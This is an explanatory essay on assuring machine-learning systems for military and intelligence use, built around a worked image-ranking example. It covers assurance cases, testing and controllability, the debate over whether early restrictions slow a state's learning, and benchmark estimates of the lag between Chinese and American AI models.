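# Assuring AI systems in national security: unexplained behaviour, testing, and the cost of falling behind

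## What it means to assure an AI system

Assuring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving decision-makers grounds for confidence that it will do what they need without causing unacceptable harm. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI to sort images, plan flights, detect cyberattacks and steer vehicles. Many of these systems use machine learning, which means they learn their behaviour from examples, and the people who built them often cannot say why they produced a particular output. Assurance takes time, and a rival may already be using a similar system and learning from it while that work is done. Officials, engineers and strategists disagree about how much assurance a defence organisation should demand before it uses a system, and how much delay it should accept to get it.

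Suppose a commander's staff watches a border by satellite, and a company offers her a model that ranks each day's surveillance images by how likely they are to show a missile launcher. In trials, analysts who start at the top of the list find the launchers in minutes instead of hours. But the company's engineers cannot explain why the model ranks one image above another.

The case is invented, but defence organisations expect to face similar ones. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined testing in the US Department of the Air Force. One speaker told the study's committee that some AI systems may perform so well that leaders will have to decide whether to field them without full trust or a complete explanation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes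 a harder case. Troops badly want a system for an upcoming combat operation, but nobody has tested it in some of the conditions they expect, and it has already misbehaved several times. Using it at once might save lives. The guidebook does not say what the responsible decision would be.

The commander has three choices. She can field the model, which means putting it into real operational use rather than a trial or exercise. She can hold it back until she knows more. Or she can field it with limits, which can be simple, such as having analysts read every image but in the order the model sets, using the model on only one stretch of the border, or forbidding anyone to choose a target based on the ranking alone.

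### Confidence and its grounds

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Department of Defense's AI office, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. This confidence covers the system only "while operating within its defined scope", so assuring a system for a border in summer does not assure it for the same border under snow. The confidence must also last throughout the system's life, so assurance lapses if nobody keeps checking. The definition does not require zero risk, which the paper describes as impossible for any system, especially one that includes AI.

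Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, describe assurance more broadly, as a set of processes for evaluating and communicating how far a system does everything it should and nothing it shouldn't, complies with the values of the organisation that deploys it, and suits the particular use. Communication is easy to overlook, but even a thorough test report can't help a commander decide whether to rely on a system if it never reaches her.

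Confidence is justified when it is no stronger than the evidence for it. The National Academies prefer justified confidence to trust, which aircrews have usually treated as a yes-or-no matter. Once the test community clears a new radar, for example, crews trust it. With AI, the National Academies expect a user's confidence to rise and fall with the task, the system's record and the user's familiarity with it. They also recommend a definition from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, under which a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. Whether they have enough depends on whose confidence is at issue, how much confidence the benefits and risks call for, and how much the evidence supports.

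The same trial can be enough for one use and far too little for another. It may well justify letting the model set the analysts' reading order, where a mistake loses an hour, but it would not justify a strike. Too little confidence in the model is also a mistake, because analysts who ignore a good ranking go back to searching by hand.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Engineers use an assurance case to set out the grounds for confidence in a system. It is a structured set of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose the commander claims that, over the coming winter, at least 95% of images that show a launcher will land in the top tenth of the day's list. Her evidence is a trial on 2,000 images from last summer, in which the model put 96 of the 100 images that showed launchers in the top tenth. She must also explain why a summer trial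 supports a claim about winter. She might argue that the satellite and the type of launcher are the same, that the model responds to the shape of the vehicle, and that snow does not hide that shape.

Without the evidence, she has only the company's word. Without the claim, she has a number, 96, but can't tell whether it is high enough or even measures what she needs. She may be more worried about how often fuel trucks crowd out launchers at the top of the list. A missing argument is the most dangerous gap because it is easy to overlook when the result beats the target, even though nobody has asked about the effect of snow.

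Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with this last failure in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked how well these suit agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. In their view, agents weaken the argument but not the claims or the evidence, so an organisation can meet every procedural requirement and still have no good reason to expect the system to behave in the field as it did in testing.

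The missing explanation weakens one step of the commander's argument, the claim that the model responds to the shape of the vehicle. The engineers cannot vouch for this claim, because the model may have picked up on tyre tracks, which snow covers. She can repair the step by finding out what the model responds to, or avoid relying on it by testing the model on winter images.

In practice an assurance case is much larger than this one. The Department of Defense advises its testers to break each top-level claim into smaller ones until each can be checked directly against evidence, and to write down possible "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, with an answer to each. It also notes that a full case takes a lot of time and money, that a case for a complex system can become hard to manage, and that it is difficult to work out how much confidence the whole structure supports when parts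 of it rest on judgement.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Much of the evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. In this example, someone runs the 2,000 images through the model and records its output for each launcher. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing from evaluation, which applies judgement to those data against stated criteria, here to decide whether 96 out of 100 is good enough.

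The Department of Defense defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a requirement in its specification, and validation as assessing whether it meets the user's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, if the contract asks for a model that finds launcher-shaped objects and the enemy puts out inflatable decoys, the model may fully meet the contract by ranking every decoy near the top, but the analysts will spend their morning examining decoys.

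The word "validation" also has a second meaning that can mislead a buyer. Machine-learning developers use "validation data" to mean the part of a dataset they use to check and tune a model while building it. A company that reports good validation results may mean only that the model did well on this data, and nobody may yet have tried it in a watch room.

Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field a system as separate from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In their account, an authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. TEVV can continue after that decision. According to the National Academies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended in 2021 that the armed services make TEVV a continuous part of setting requirements, development,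 deployment, training and maintenance.

### Why nobody can say how the model does it

In a conventional program, programmers write down the behaviour. They might tell the program to flag any object longer than ten metres with four axles, and anyone who wonders why it flagged a bus can read the rule. Developers train a network by showing it many labelled images instead of writing such rules (vision models usually need millions, according to the National Academies). An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well. The resulting very large set of numbers determines every output the model will produce, but no single number stands for "axle" the way a line of code does.

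The behaviour therefore depends on the examples, which never cover everything. The National Academies distinguish soundness, meaning that each sample is a legitimate input, from completeness, meaning that the samples together cover the inputs the system will meet. Completeness is much harder to achieve, and even finding the gaps can be very difficult. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes in an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is usually no formal theory to guarantee how a network will behave.

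Richard and colleagues note that the developers of the largest general-purpose models cannot interpret their models' internal mechanisms either, so they mostly evaluate the models by choosing inputs and observing what happens. Researchers have methods for looking inside a network or producing reasons for its outputs, but a plausible reason may not match what the network computed.

### Unexplained, unpredictable, untested, uncontrolled

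A staff officer who opposes the image-ranking model might say that nobody understands it. The complaint could mean four different things, each with a different remedy.

A system's behaviour is unexplained when people can observe it, and sometimes predict it, without knowing what inside the system causes it. It is unpredictable when they cannot say beforehand what the system will do. The ranking model's behaviour is unexplained but fairly predictable on summer images, where it keeps placing launchers near the top. Behaviour can also be explained but unpredictable. For example, a decoy drone might run a ten-line program that chooses each evasive turn at random. Any engineer could explain the program completely, but nobody could predict the drone's next turn.

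"Untested" describes what people have done with a system, so a system can be explained and predictable but still untested. A formula for fuel loads that a logistics officer has just typed into a spreadsheet is one example. A system can also be tested under some conditions and untested under others. A company may have tested its model on summer images but not on snow, and an update to the model could put even the summer results in doubt.

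A system is uncontrolled when nobody can monitor and correct it as it operates. An unguided artillery rocket is uncontrolled because nobody can call it back after launch, even though it is well explained, thoroughly tested and predictable to within a known spread. The ranking model is unexplained but controlled, because any analyst can ignore its list or switch it off.

These properties affect one another. The Department of Defense warns that black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot examine, lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. The officer who reads the fuel formula can predict its answer for a load nobody has tried. The ranking model has no comparable formula to read, so testers can predict its behaviour in roughly the conditions they have tested, and less reliably beyond them. The department also recommends continuous testing to keep the behaviour of black-box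 components predictable and safe even when their mechanisms remain unknown. That seems right for conditions testers can reproduce, but continuous testing offers much less assurance about conditions they cannot.

US policy has its own terms for some of this. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House directive issued that June, requires national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table gives the memorandum's definitions, slightly shortened, and what each would mean for the commander.

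| Property | Definition | For the image-ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions | Launchers land near the top on summer images, day after day |
| Robustness | Ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | They still do in snow, in haze, or with a new satellite |
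| Steerability | Ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives | Engineers can make it favour radar vehicles over launchers |
| Controllability | Ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | Analysts notice when it misses launchers, and can correct it |

The four do not include explainability, so a system could meet them all even if its makers could not say why it works. Steerability, however, concerns "internal behavior", and it seems hard to demonstrate without some knowledge of how the system works inside. Controllability also requires more than an off switch. If analysts read only the top of the list, they never see the launchers that the model placed at the bottom, so they are not monitoring outcomes. Checking a daily random sample from the bottom would fix that, and the commander could impose this kind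 of limit from the start.

The memorandum also extends the term assurance to suppliers. Under the same heading, the White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a system the forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement concerns control of the system, so a model could meet it and still rank images badly.

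### What sets national security apart

Hospitals and banks that buy AI face most of these questions too, but the commander's position is worse in several respects. The first is that an enemy is trying to make her system fail. Banks face fraudsters, so the difference is one of degree, but a hostile state has far greater means. Unlike the fog that blinds a car's cameras, an opposing army acts deliberately and tries something else if the first attempt fails. The Department of Defense cautions that small, clever changes to an input can easily deceive machine-learning components, and that an enemy can disrupt, deny or falsify the data links that autonomous systems rely on. An enemy may also tamper with the data from which a model learns. The trial result of 96 out of 100 came from launchers whose crews were not trying to beat this particular model.

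An adversary can also exploit weaknesses that separate inspections miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a case where a security team checks a robot's software for known weaknesses and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither has considered that a specially made pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously.

Secrecy makes evidence harder to collect and share. Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They concluded that government bodies often know less than their suppliers about the technology they plan to deploy, and that suppliers need stronger incentives to be open about it. The Department of Defense tells its testers to expect some vendors to withhold important data as proprietary. Classification limits what government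 organisations can share with each other. The enemy also conceals its plans and tactics and spreads false information about them.

The events that matter most are also rare and severe. Powell and Oswald point out that tolerance for error is low in national security, and that systems must meet a higher threshold of robustness, security and legal compliance than in other public uses. Yet the commander most needs the ranking to be right when launchers are moving before a real attack, which may happen once in her career or never. According to the National Academies, data on rare events are extremely hard to gather, and data on events that have not yet happened can be obtained only through simulation. The Department of Defense says that simulated environments often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare.

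Makers of self-driving cars can get around this difficulty by collecting data from real driving. Their training fleets are on the road every day and can produce petabytes of data a week, according to the National Academies, and some companies save the moments when the software and the human driver disagree for use in retraining. Armed forces mostly lack an equivalent source of combat data in peacetime. Even in a war, the data might not get through, because many commercial retraining tools assume a constant, fast connection, and the National Academies expect most Air Force operations to lack one, especially in a crisis.

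Holding the model back would only partly help the commander. If she waits until winter, she will get images of launchers in snow, but not of launchers disguised to defeat her model, because no enemy has reason to disguise them that way before she uses it. Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that some of the evidence about agents can come only from agents in service, and that the decision to field them must therefore remain open to revision for as long as they run.

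## The argument that early restrictions slow a state's learning

If the commander holds her image-ranking model back until winter, her analysts lose a season of quicker searches. They also lose a season of learning what the model is good for, when it misleads them, and how to arrange their work around it. Both losses are part of the cost of delay, which is the benefits and learning an organisation gives up by not using a system yet.

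Some American officials think their country has already lost too much by holding back on AI. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report the view of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that the department has historically under-deployed AI. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the fear behind such statements, which is that rivals may see the promise of AI sooner, move faster, and spread it more widely through their forces. The essay then criticises this fear as too binary.

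The case against early restriction can be set out in four premises:

1. People find the best uses of a general technology mostly by using it.
2. A restriction that comes before anyone understands the technology's harms also stops harmless and useful uses.
3. A state that misses the experience cannot quickly buy or copy it later.
4. Rivals gain that experience in the meantime.

If all four claims are true, an early restriction has a drawback for security. A general technology here means one that, like electricity or the computer, keeps improving for decades and comes to be used in almost every field.

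An official can accept that early restrictions slow a state's learning and still impose them to prevent something worse. The argument also depends on every one of its premises. If planners could work out the best uses without using the systems, a pause would slow their learning very little, and if a state could buy the experience later, it would soon catch up. Establishing whether rivals are pulling ahead requires evidence about particular countries at a particular time, which no general theory of technology can provide.

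### When a restriction is premature

Critics of early restrictions often call them premature, which makes them sound mistaken by definition. More precisely, a restriction is premature if the officials who impose it do not yet know enough about a technology's harms to tell which uses cause them.

Suppose the commander forbids her staff to choose a target from the model's ranking alone. That rule is early but not premature, because she already knows from the summer trial that only 96 of the about 200 images in the top tenth of the list showed launchers. Banning the model from the building because it might do some unspecified harm would be premature, but it might still be right if the possible harm were grave and irreversible.

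The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in 1980. Society can control a technology while it is young, but cannot yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Early in the history of the car, for example, manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee how millions of cars would pollute the air.

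Opponents of early restriction can cite the first half of this dilemma, but the second half, that waiting makes control harder, counts against them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, while groups that benefit from it resist changes. A headquarters that has cut its analysts and rewritten its procedures around a ranking model would find it hard to give the model up, even after discovering a serious fault.

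Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep several options open, rather than ban a technology early or leave it unrestricted, and to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Where they could not estimate the cost of correction, they should favour options with low fixed costs. He also thought that competition, including between states, made good control harder because it narrows the options people consider and weakens their critical judgement. Annett and Giordano similarly worry that rivalry over military AI can make institutions less tolerant of deep evaluation. A rival's progress is therefore a reason to move quickly, but also to be suspicious of rushed judgements.

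### Uses that nobody planned

There is good evidence for one part of premise 1, that people are bad at predicting what a general technology will do for armed forces. *Engines of power*, by Ding and Dafoe, studies how militaries took up electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. In 1889 one publication imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and in 1896 another predicted electric rays of destruction. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world.

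The rays never came, and armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights, firing guns, and above all telephones and wireless. On the new battleships of the early twentieth century, electrical range finders and communications let officers direct heavy guns from one place and shoot accurately at long range. Ding and Dafoe conclude that people have very limited ability to foresee how a general technology will affect war, partly because each use depends on other inventions that do not exist yet.

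Armed forces do not necessarily have to use a technology themselves to learn about it. Civilian firms did much of the learning about electricity. Before 1898, for instance, the US Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian industry was already moving to alternating current, and the Army eventually adopted the commercial standard. If the Army had banned electricity from its forts for a few years, American engineers would have kept learning about it at much the same rate, but the Army would have missed knowledge specific to forts.

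The US Navy's early aircraft carriers are a better example of that kind of knowledge. In the 1920s the navy had one small experimental carrier, USS *Langley*, which planners had expected to carry no more than a dozen aircraft. Captain Joseph Reeves wanted to operate 42. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, he changed how crews loaded the deck and increased the tempo of flying, which some longer-serving aviators thought dangerous. His methods became the basis of all US carrier flight operations.

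The most important change was a barrier across the deck, which let a plane land behind it while others stood parked in front. According to Naval Gazing (2025), a hobbyist history site, this cut the time per landing from three and a half minutes to 90 seconds or less. At that pace, 42 aircraft could land in about an hour instead of almost two and a half, which mattered a great deal because the last pilot in the queue would be running out of fuel. Crews accepted that a plane that missed the wires would hit the barrier and suffer some damage.

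Nobody seems to have worked all this out before *Langley* went to sea, so the case supports premise 1. It is much weaker evidence about restrictions, because no rule had kept other navies from learning the same thing. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) points out that the British invented the aircraft carrier. But the Royal Navy was so committed to the battleship that it first valued carriers almost entirely for launching planes to spot for battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. The British had carriers and practice in using them, but an organisation learns less from using a tool when it has already decided what the tool is for.

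### What a broad restriction would stop

Premise 2 is easiest to defend when the rules apply to AI as a whole. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists artificial intelligence among the labels that cover many activities with different dangers. Rules written around such a label can restrict harmless activities and miss harmful ones. For example, a ban on language models in military networks until somebody can explain their outputs would stop a model from proposing targets, but it would also stop one from helping a recruiter find the right waiver form.

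Army staff have reported large savings from these more modest uses. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, covered a November 2026 talk by Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. His team built one agent for cyber work with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, and another for a White House task force on the football World Cup. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports a third case from the Army's personnel command.

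| Task | Without the tool | With the tool | Who gives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne | 100 hours | 15 hours | The officer whose team built the tool |
| Spot reports for the World Cup task force | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | The same officer |
| Updating 30,000 position descriptions | 45 people for 30 days | 3 people for under two weeks | An Army official |

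These numbers deserve some caution. The man whose team built the tools gave the first two while urging his audience to build more. In the third case, the 45 people are an estimate of what the old method would have needed, and nobody ran the two methods side by side. The time savings also don't measure how many mistakes the tools make. Staff at one Army division, who describe their own time savings in MilitarySpot's *Army Employs AI to Sharpen Combat Edge*, add that people still have to refine the final products.

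Even if the true savings are half as large, a blanket ban would have stopped something useful. But the figures do not show that a division with these tools would fight better. Writing reports in 90 seconds frees up a unit's time, but that time still has to be used well.

Premise 2 has two weaknesses. The first is that harmless uses are not always easy to recognise. At the same event that MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical logistics system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. A user asks it which units will probably have trouble being ready in the next 60 days. The request looks like clerical work, but the answer is a list of the force's weak points that no document contained before and that would be valuable to an enemy.

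The argument's other weakness is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over four decades involved harms whose mechanisms were already understood, whether or not the technology was new. Regulators did not need to understand every new industrial process to know what its smoke would do. Much of what worries people about military AI is also familiar, including leaked secrets, misidentified targets, and operators who trust a machine when they should not. An early rule aimed at one of these harms need not be premature, and premise 2 does not apply to it.

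### Whether a late starter can catch up

Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the main theory for premise 3, how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it takes to adopt. Expensive hardware with no civilian market spreads slowly, and so do innovations that threaten the people at the top of an organisation, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Being the first country to master an innovation is worth much more when it spreads slowly, because that country can then keep its lead.

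Carrier warfare spread slowly. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt it and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz judged that China's navy, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it. The military use of railways spread faster. Prussia was the first to combine them with rifles and the telegraph to move an army quickly, but every country in Europe had access to the same inventions, and other armies reorganised to do the same.

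AI could follow either path, depending on the use. Image recognition has a large commercial market, so a state that starts late can buy much of what it needs, although it must still protect the product against hacking and deception. Software that coordinates an entire battle has no obvious civilian counterpart and may be much harder to copy. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's generality to limit the advantage of moving first in most applications. This makes premises 1 and 3 hard to hold together, because the generality that makes AI's best uses so hard to foresee also, on his account, makes a lead hard to keep.

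Ding and Dafoe disagree with him about catching up. They argue that buying one electric generator does not electrify a military, and that spreading a general-purpose technology through a whole force is slow work that favours countries with a strong civilian industry. They compare Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia's armed forces sponsored electrical research, trained scientists, subsidised industry and tested equipment. Yet one of the two main Russian armies at the battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans got hold of detailed Russian marching orders.

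Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines to check whether Russia lagged behind Britain simply because it was poor and badly run. Submarines had few civilian uses and needed a much narrower set of skills, and Russia came much closer to Britain with them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. General backwardness is therefore a less convincing explanation, although Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electricity is a single case.

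If they are right, premise 3 is true but does not help the argument much. Russia could not quickly acquire engineers and an electrical industry, but a rule about military use would not have created or destroyed either. Early military experience did not make up for their absence. Russia jammed Japanese radio in 1904, a pioneering use of electronic warfare in combat, but ten years later it could not run its own communications.

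The effect of a pause also depends on how long adoption takes. British warships carried wireless by 1900, but in 1914 the navy's global radio network was still patchy, and some important military uses of electricity, such as radar, came only in the 1940s. *Help Wanted*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a similar view of AI as a "normal" technology, which will take decades to spread through society and so leaves time for choices about benefits and risks. A six-month pause looks small against decades. It would matter more if experience compounded, so that a force that learned a lot this year could learn faster next year. The history of electricity is not enough to tell whether it does. Faster progress in AI since *Help Wanted* was published may have shortened the timescale, though it does not make armies reorganise any faster.

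Organisations also delay adopting technology when no restriction requires it. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, repeats the Defense Innovation Board's warning that the Department of Defense "does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption ..."

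Recent experience suggests the same. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. They supported removing many Pentagon rules, but report that even after a January 2026 strategy to speed up adoption, the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They blame shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and evaluation staff, along with slow security approvals, the only one of these causes that is a restriction in the ordinary sense.

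### What exercises leave out

*Langley* also provides the best objection to the argument. Reeves developed his methods in peacetime, through trials and fleet exercises. According to a U.S. Navy history, senior officers used the ship cautiously and mostly for defence. Before the 1926 exercise, Reeves set out to prove them wrong and pushed his pilots and crews to the limit. If a navy can learn that much without a war, a government can forbid operational use of an AI system and still learn a great deal through experiments. It would also find many of the system's faults during those experiments, where they do less damage.

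Defenders of early use can answer that trials lack real users, real data and real opponents. Analysts in a trial know that they are being watched and that no launcher will fire if they are wrong. Tired analysts on a night shift, four months into real use, may treat the ranking differently. A trial also uses only the images somebody managed to collect, and the opponent, if there is one, is a colleague following a script.

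Opponents are probably the hardest of these to replace. Drone crews in Ukraine have had to keep changing their equipment and software as Russian jamming changes, and they could not have learned which changes to make from any exercise beforehand. *AI on the Frontline*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes developers who refined live battlefield software while units were fighting, so that updates reached commanders in days instead of months. But it warns that forces can adopt AI faster than they develop doctrine, training and oversight, which leaves them with risks they have not prepared for.

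Wartime cases like these show that militaries learn quickly when fighting an enemy. They do not show that a country at peace should use unproven systems, since a country under invasion has much less to lose by doing so. They also complicate premise 3. If a jammer makes last month's fix useless, much of what early users learn soon goes out of date, and a rival who skipped it has missed little. The habit of revising equipment every week, with engineers close to the front and commanders who let them work, probably lasts longer than those lessons and is harder to copy.

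The US Navy learned to use its carriers in a similar way after 1941. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes how combat and repeated organisational learning turned a fragile and uncertain capability into the centre of US sea power. Another reading is that the navy had largely the right idea before the war but lacked the ships, defences and senior aviators to carry it out. On that reading, the navy had already learned most of what mattered from exercises, and the war brought the money and promotions it needed to apply those lessons.

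Supporters of the reply about opponents tend to overlook a further limit. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) warns that success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to performance in combat. Success in a peacetime headquarters may be a poor guide too, because the users and images are real but there may be no enemy trying to fool the model.

People who defend military networks face foreign intruders every day, even in peacetime, and learn from each attempt. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a Weapon* quotes one soldier's claim that an AI tool for this work "empowers one analyst to act as many", though this is the Army's account of its own tool. Still, a ban on operational use would deprive people in network defence and much intelligence work of experience that exercises cannot easily supply. But peacetime use would not provide such experience with a system that chooses targets in a major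 war.

### Research, trials and operational use

A restriction can apply to research, to trials or to operational use, and the learning argument has a different force in each case.

Research is often the easiest activity to control. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because they feared they might create something dangerous and let it escape. Early the next year researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. American health officials turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that restraint was practical because public agencies controlled much of the funding and the scientists formed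 a small, close network who could debate the matter among themselves.

The feared catastrophe never happened, perhaps because the precautions worked, the danger was never real, or everyone was lucky. The article does not rule out any of these explanations. The pause did not obviously damage learning either, and by 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made with the technique. So an early restriction on research can do little harm if it is short, covers only some experiments, and is replaced by graded rules as people learn more. The case does not show that a state could pause alone without disadvantage, because scientists in other countries also took part and no rival was known to be racing ahead.

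AI research looks different in the ways that mattered in that case. Companies do much of it, with their own money and for commercial reasons. If a defence ministry forbade its own scientists to study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, it would do little to slow their development. The ministry would mainly end up knowing less about the models it buys.

The argument is strongest against restrictions on trials. A restriction is premature when officials cannot yet tell harmful uses from harmless ones, and trials are a main way of finding out. If the rule forbids trials as well, it keeps officials from learning how to narrow it, and it may stay premature for years. Trials can do harm, as the worried aviators aboard *Langley* understood, but the organisers can choose the place, the people and the limits. The commander could run her model for months on images that analysts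 had already searched by hand, without anyone's safety depending on the results.

States can learn more from operational use, but they also risk more. The oldest example people cite of an early restriction is the 1899 Hague declaration, in which states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods for five years. It is hard to find any signatory that it slowed. The declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, so they could still build, fly and test whatever they liked, and the first Zeppelin flew in Germany in 1900. Italy had also signed, and in 1911, after the declaration had expired, its airmen in Libya became the first to bomb an enemy from an aeroplane.

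In 1907 the conference renewed the ban, which the United States and Britain accepted but Germany, France, Italy, Russia and Japan did not. The United States then entered the First World War far behind the European powers in military aviation. The ban alone does not seem to explain this, because Britain had accepted it too and did not fall behind in the same way. The case shows that a ban on one use in war can leave research and trials alone. However, it is not evidence that a state can give up a valuable weapon without disadvantage, because in 1899 there was very little that anyone could usefully drop from a balloon, and several powers declined to renew the ban once airships had begun to look useful.

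A modern ban on operational use would often give up more than the signatories did in 1899, since some AI systems already do useful work. How much a state learns after lifting the ban depends on how people then use the system. Kane and Chaudhry warn that when nobody has mapped how a model fails, its operators learn not to trust it and work around it. If the commander's analysts find two bad mistakes in the model's output during its first week, they may quietly go back to searching by hand, and she would learn almost nothing from having the model in service.

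## What falling behind means and how it can be measured

"Falling behind" can refer to a gap in the best available models, in how many people and units use them, or in how far a force has rebuilt its tactics and organisation around them. A commander whose analysts quietly ignore her model can be behind a rival headquarters that has the same software.

A country can lead on one of these and trail on another. In May 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany, and the heavier French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. But most French tanks had no radio, and French commanders scattered many of them among infantry units. The Germans put radios in nearly all of theirs and grouped them in divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers. Comparing only the best tanks would have suggested that France was ahead, but Germany defeated it within weeks.

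Different restrictions affect different gaps. Limits on training large models, or on buying the chips for it, affect the quality of the models a country can build. A ban on operational use doesn't affect the models' quality but keeps units from using them. Rules about procedure can hold back reorganisation even when everyone has the tool. If the commander gave every analyst the model but required them to finish the old search by hand first, they would all count as users, but their working day would be no shorter.

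The argument that early restrictions slow a state's learning is mostly about use and reorganisation. Nearly all the published measurements are about models.

### The lag between leading models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lag then was 14 months.

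Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

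| What the testers compared | Period | Estimated lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models, many subjects | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, many subjects | From January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
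| Two open-weight models and closed models, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The open-weight figures do not measure how far one country lags behind another, though they can appear to because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. There are exceptions: Alibaba has sold access to some strong models without releasing them for download, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model. The US Army could also download an open-weight Chinese model, whatever its policy on doing so. All these tests exclude any models that companies or governments in either country keep to themselves.

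AISI warns that its results don't measure skills other than hacking. Its simulated networks also have no active defenders. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing, but later tests make that less certain. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer Chinese model 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's own measure of hacking skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another new Chinese model beat its open-weight rivals in a joint British and American test but remained well behind the leading American models.

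The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro is about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, and eight months behind on CAISI's own. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On a well-known set of science questions, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On abstract puzzles that the test's makers keep mostly secret, the scores were 46% and 79%. A developer can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, but can't easily do so for questions it has never seen. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more credible, though it is part of one of the two competing governments.

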